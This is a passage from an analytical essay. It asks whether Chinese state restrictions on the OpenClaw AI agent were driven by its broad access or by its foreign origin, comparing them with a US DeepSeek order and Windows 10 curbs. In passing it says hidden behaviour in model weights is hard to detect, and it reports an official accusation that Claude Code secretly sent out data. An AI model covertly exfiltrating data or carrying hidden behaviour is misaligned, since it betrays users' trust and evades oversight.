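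In the American order, Mullin included third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology, even though DeepSeek publishes many of its models for anyone to download and an American company can run them on its own servers without sending anything to China. If Chinese officials had applied the same rule to OpenClaw, state offices could not have used Tencent's QClaw, Baidu's DuClaw or the system that Futian district adapted for its civil servants. Instead, China Daily praised Futian's system.

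The United States has a better reason to distrust a local copy of a Chinese model than China has to distrust an adapted copy of OpenClaw. Programmers can read OpenClaw's code, but nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour in the billions of numbers that make up a model.

The NVDB's warnings about the two foreign agents also differed. Its March warnings about OpenClaw concerned weaknesses that would be just as dangerous in a Chinese product, but in July it named Anthropic as an American company and accused its product of secretly sending out data. Evidently the NVDB was willing to accuse a foreign developer publicly when it had evidence. It may have had no such evidence against OpenClaw's developer in March, or the internal notices may have been franker than the public advice. The Windows 10 case shows that state bodies can act on concerns they don't explain.

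Investors also reacted differently to the cases. Shares in two Chinese software companies rose by the daily limit of 20% after the Windows 10 report, according to Tom's Hardware. On the day of the Claude Code warning, Zhipu rose 13% and Alibaba 12%, according to Huxiu, which attributed the gains to expectations that Chinese tools would win customers. Shares in Tencent and MiniMax fell after the OpenClaw report, so investors seem to have expected the restriction to hurt Chinese versions as well as the original. AI shares move for many reasons, and these changes are better evidence of how investors understood the restriction than of what officials intended.

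The best evidence would be how offices treated a Chinese agent that an employee had installed without permission. If the notices allowed QClaw on an ordinary work computer but forbade OpenClaw, origin must have mattered a great deal, but Bloomberg's phrase "related apps" is too vague to show whether they did. The banks' restrictions on agents as a category and the trust companies' later rule on uploads fit a concern about access.

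The agents that state banks built for their own use fit either explanation, because they were Chinese and the banks controlled what they could access. Futian's system is more helpful for choosing between the explanations because China Daily presented it as a version of OpenClaw, so its foreign origin was public. Wuxi's draft subsidy plan also accepted the foreign program, provided that it worked with domestic technology and had limited permissions. That condition reflects both concerns, and many officials probably held both.

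On balance, OpenClaw's broad access explains the notices better than its foreign origin does. A Chinese-made program with the same permissions, weak defaults and sudden popularity would probably have drawn a similar warning in March. Foreign origin may have made some offices stricter, especially those already told to give up foreign phones and security software. By contrast, foreign origin better explains the curb on Windows 10, because state offices had to remove even its government edition, which was supervised, adapted to Chinese rules and majority-owned by the Chinese side of the venture.
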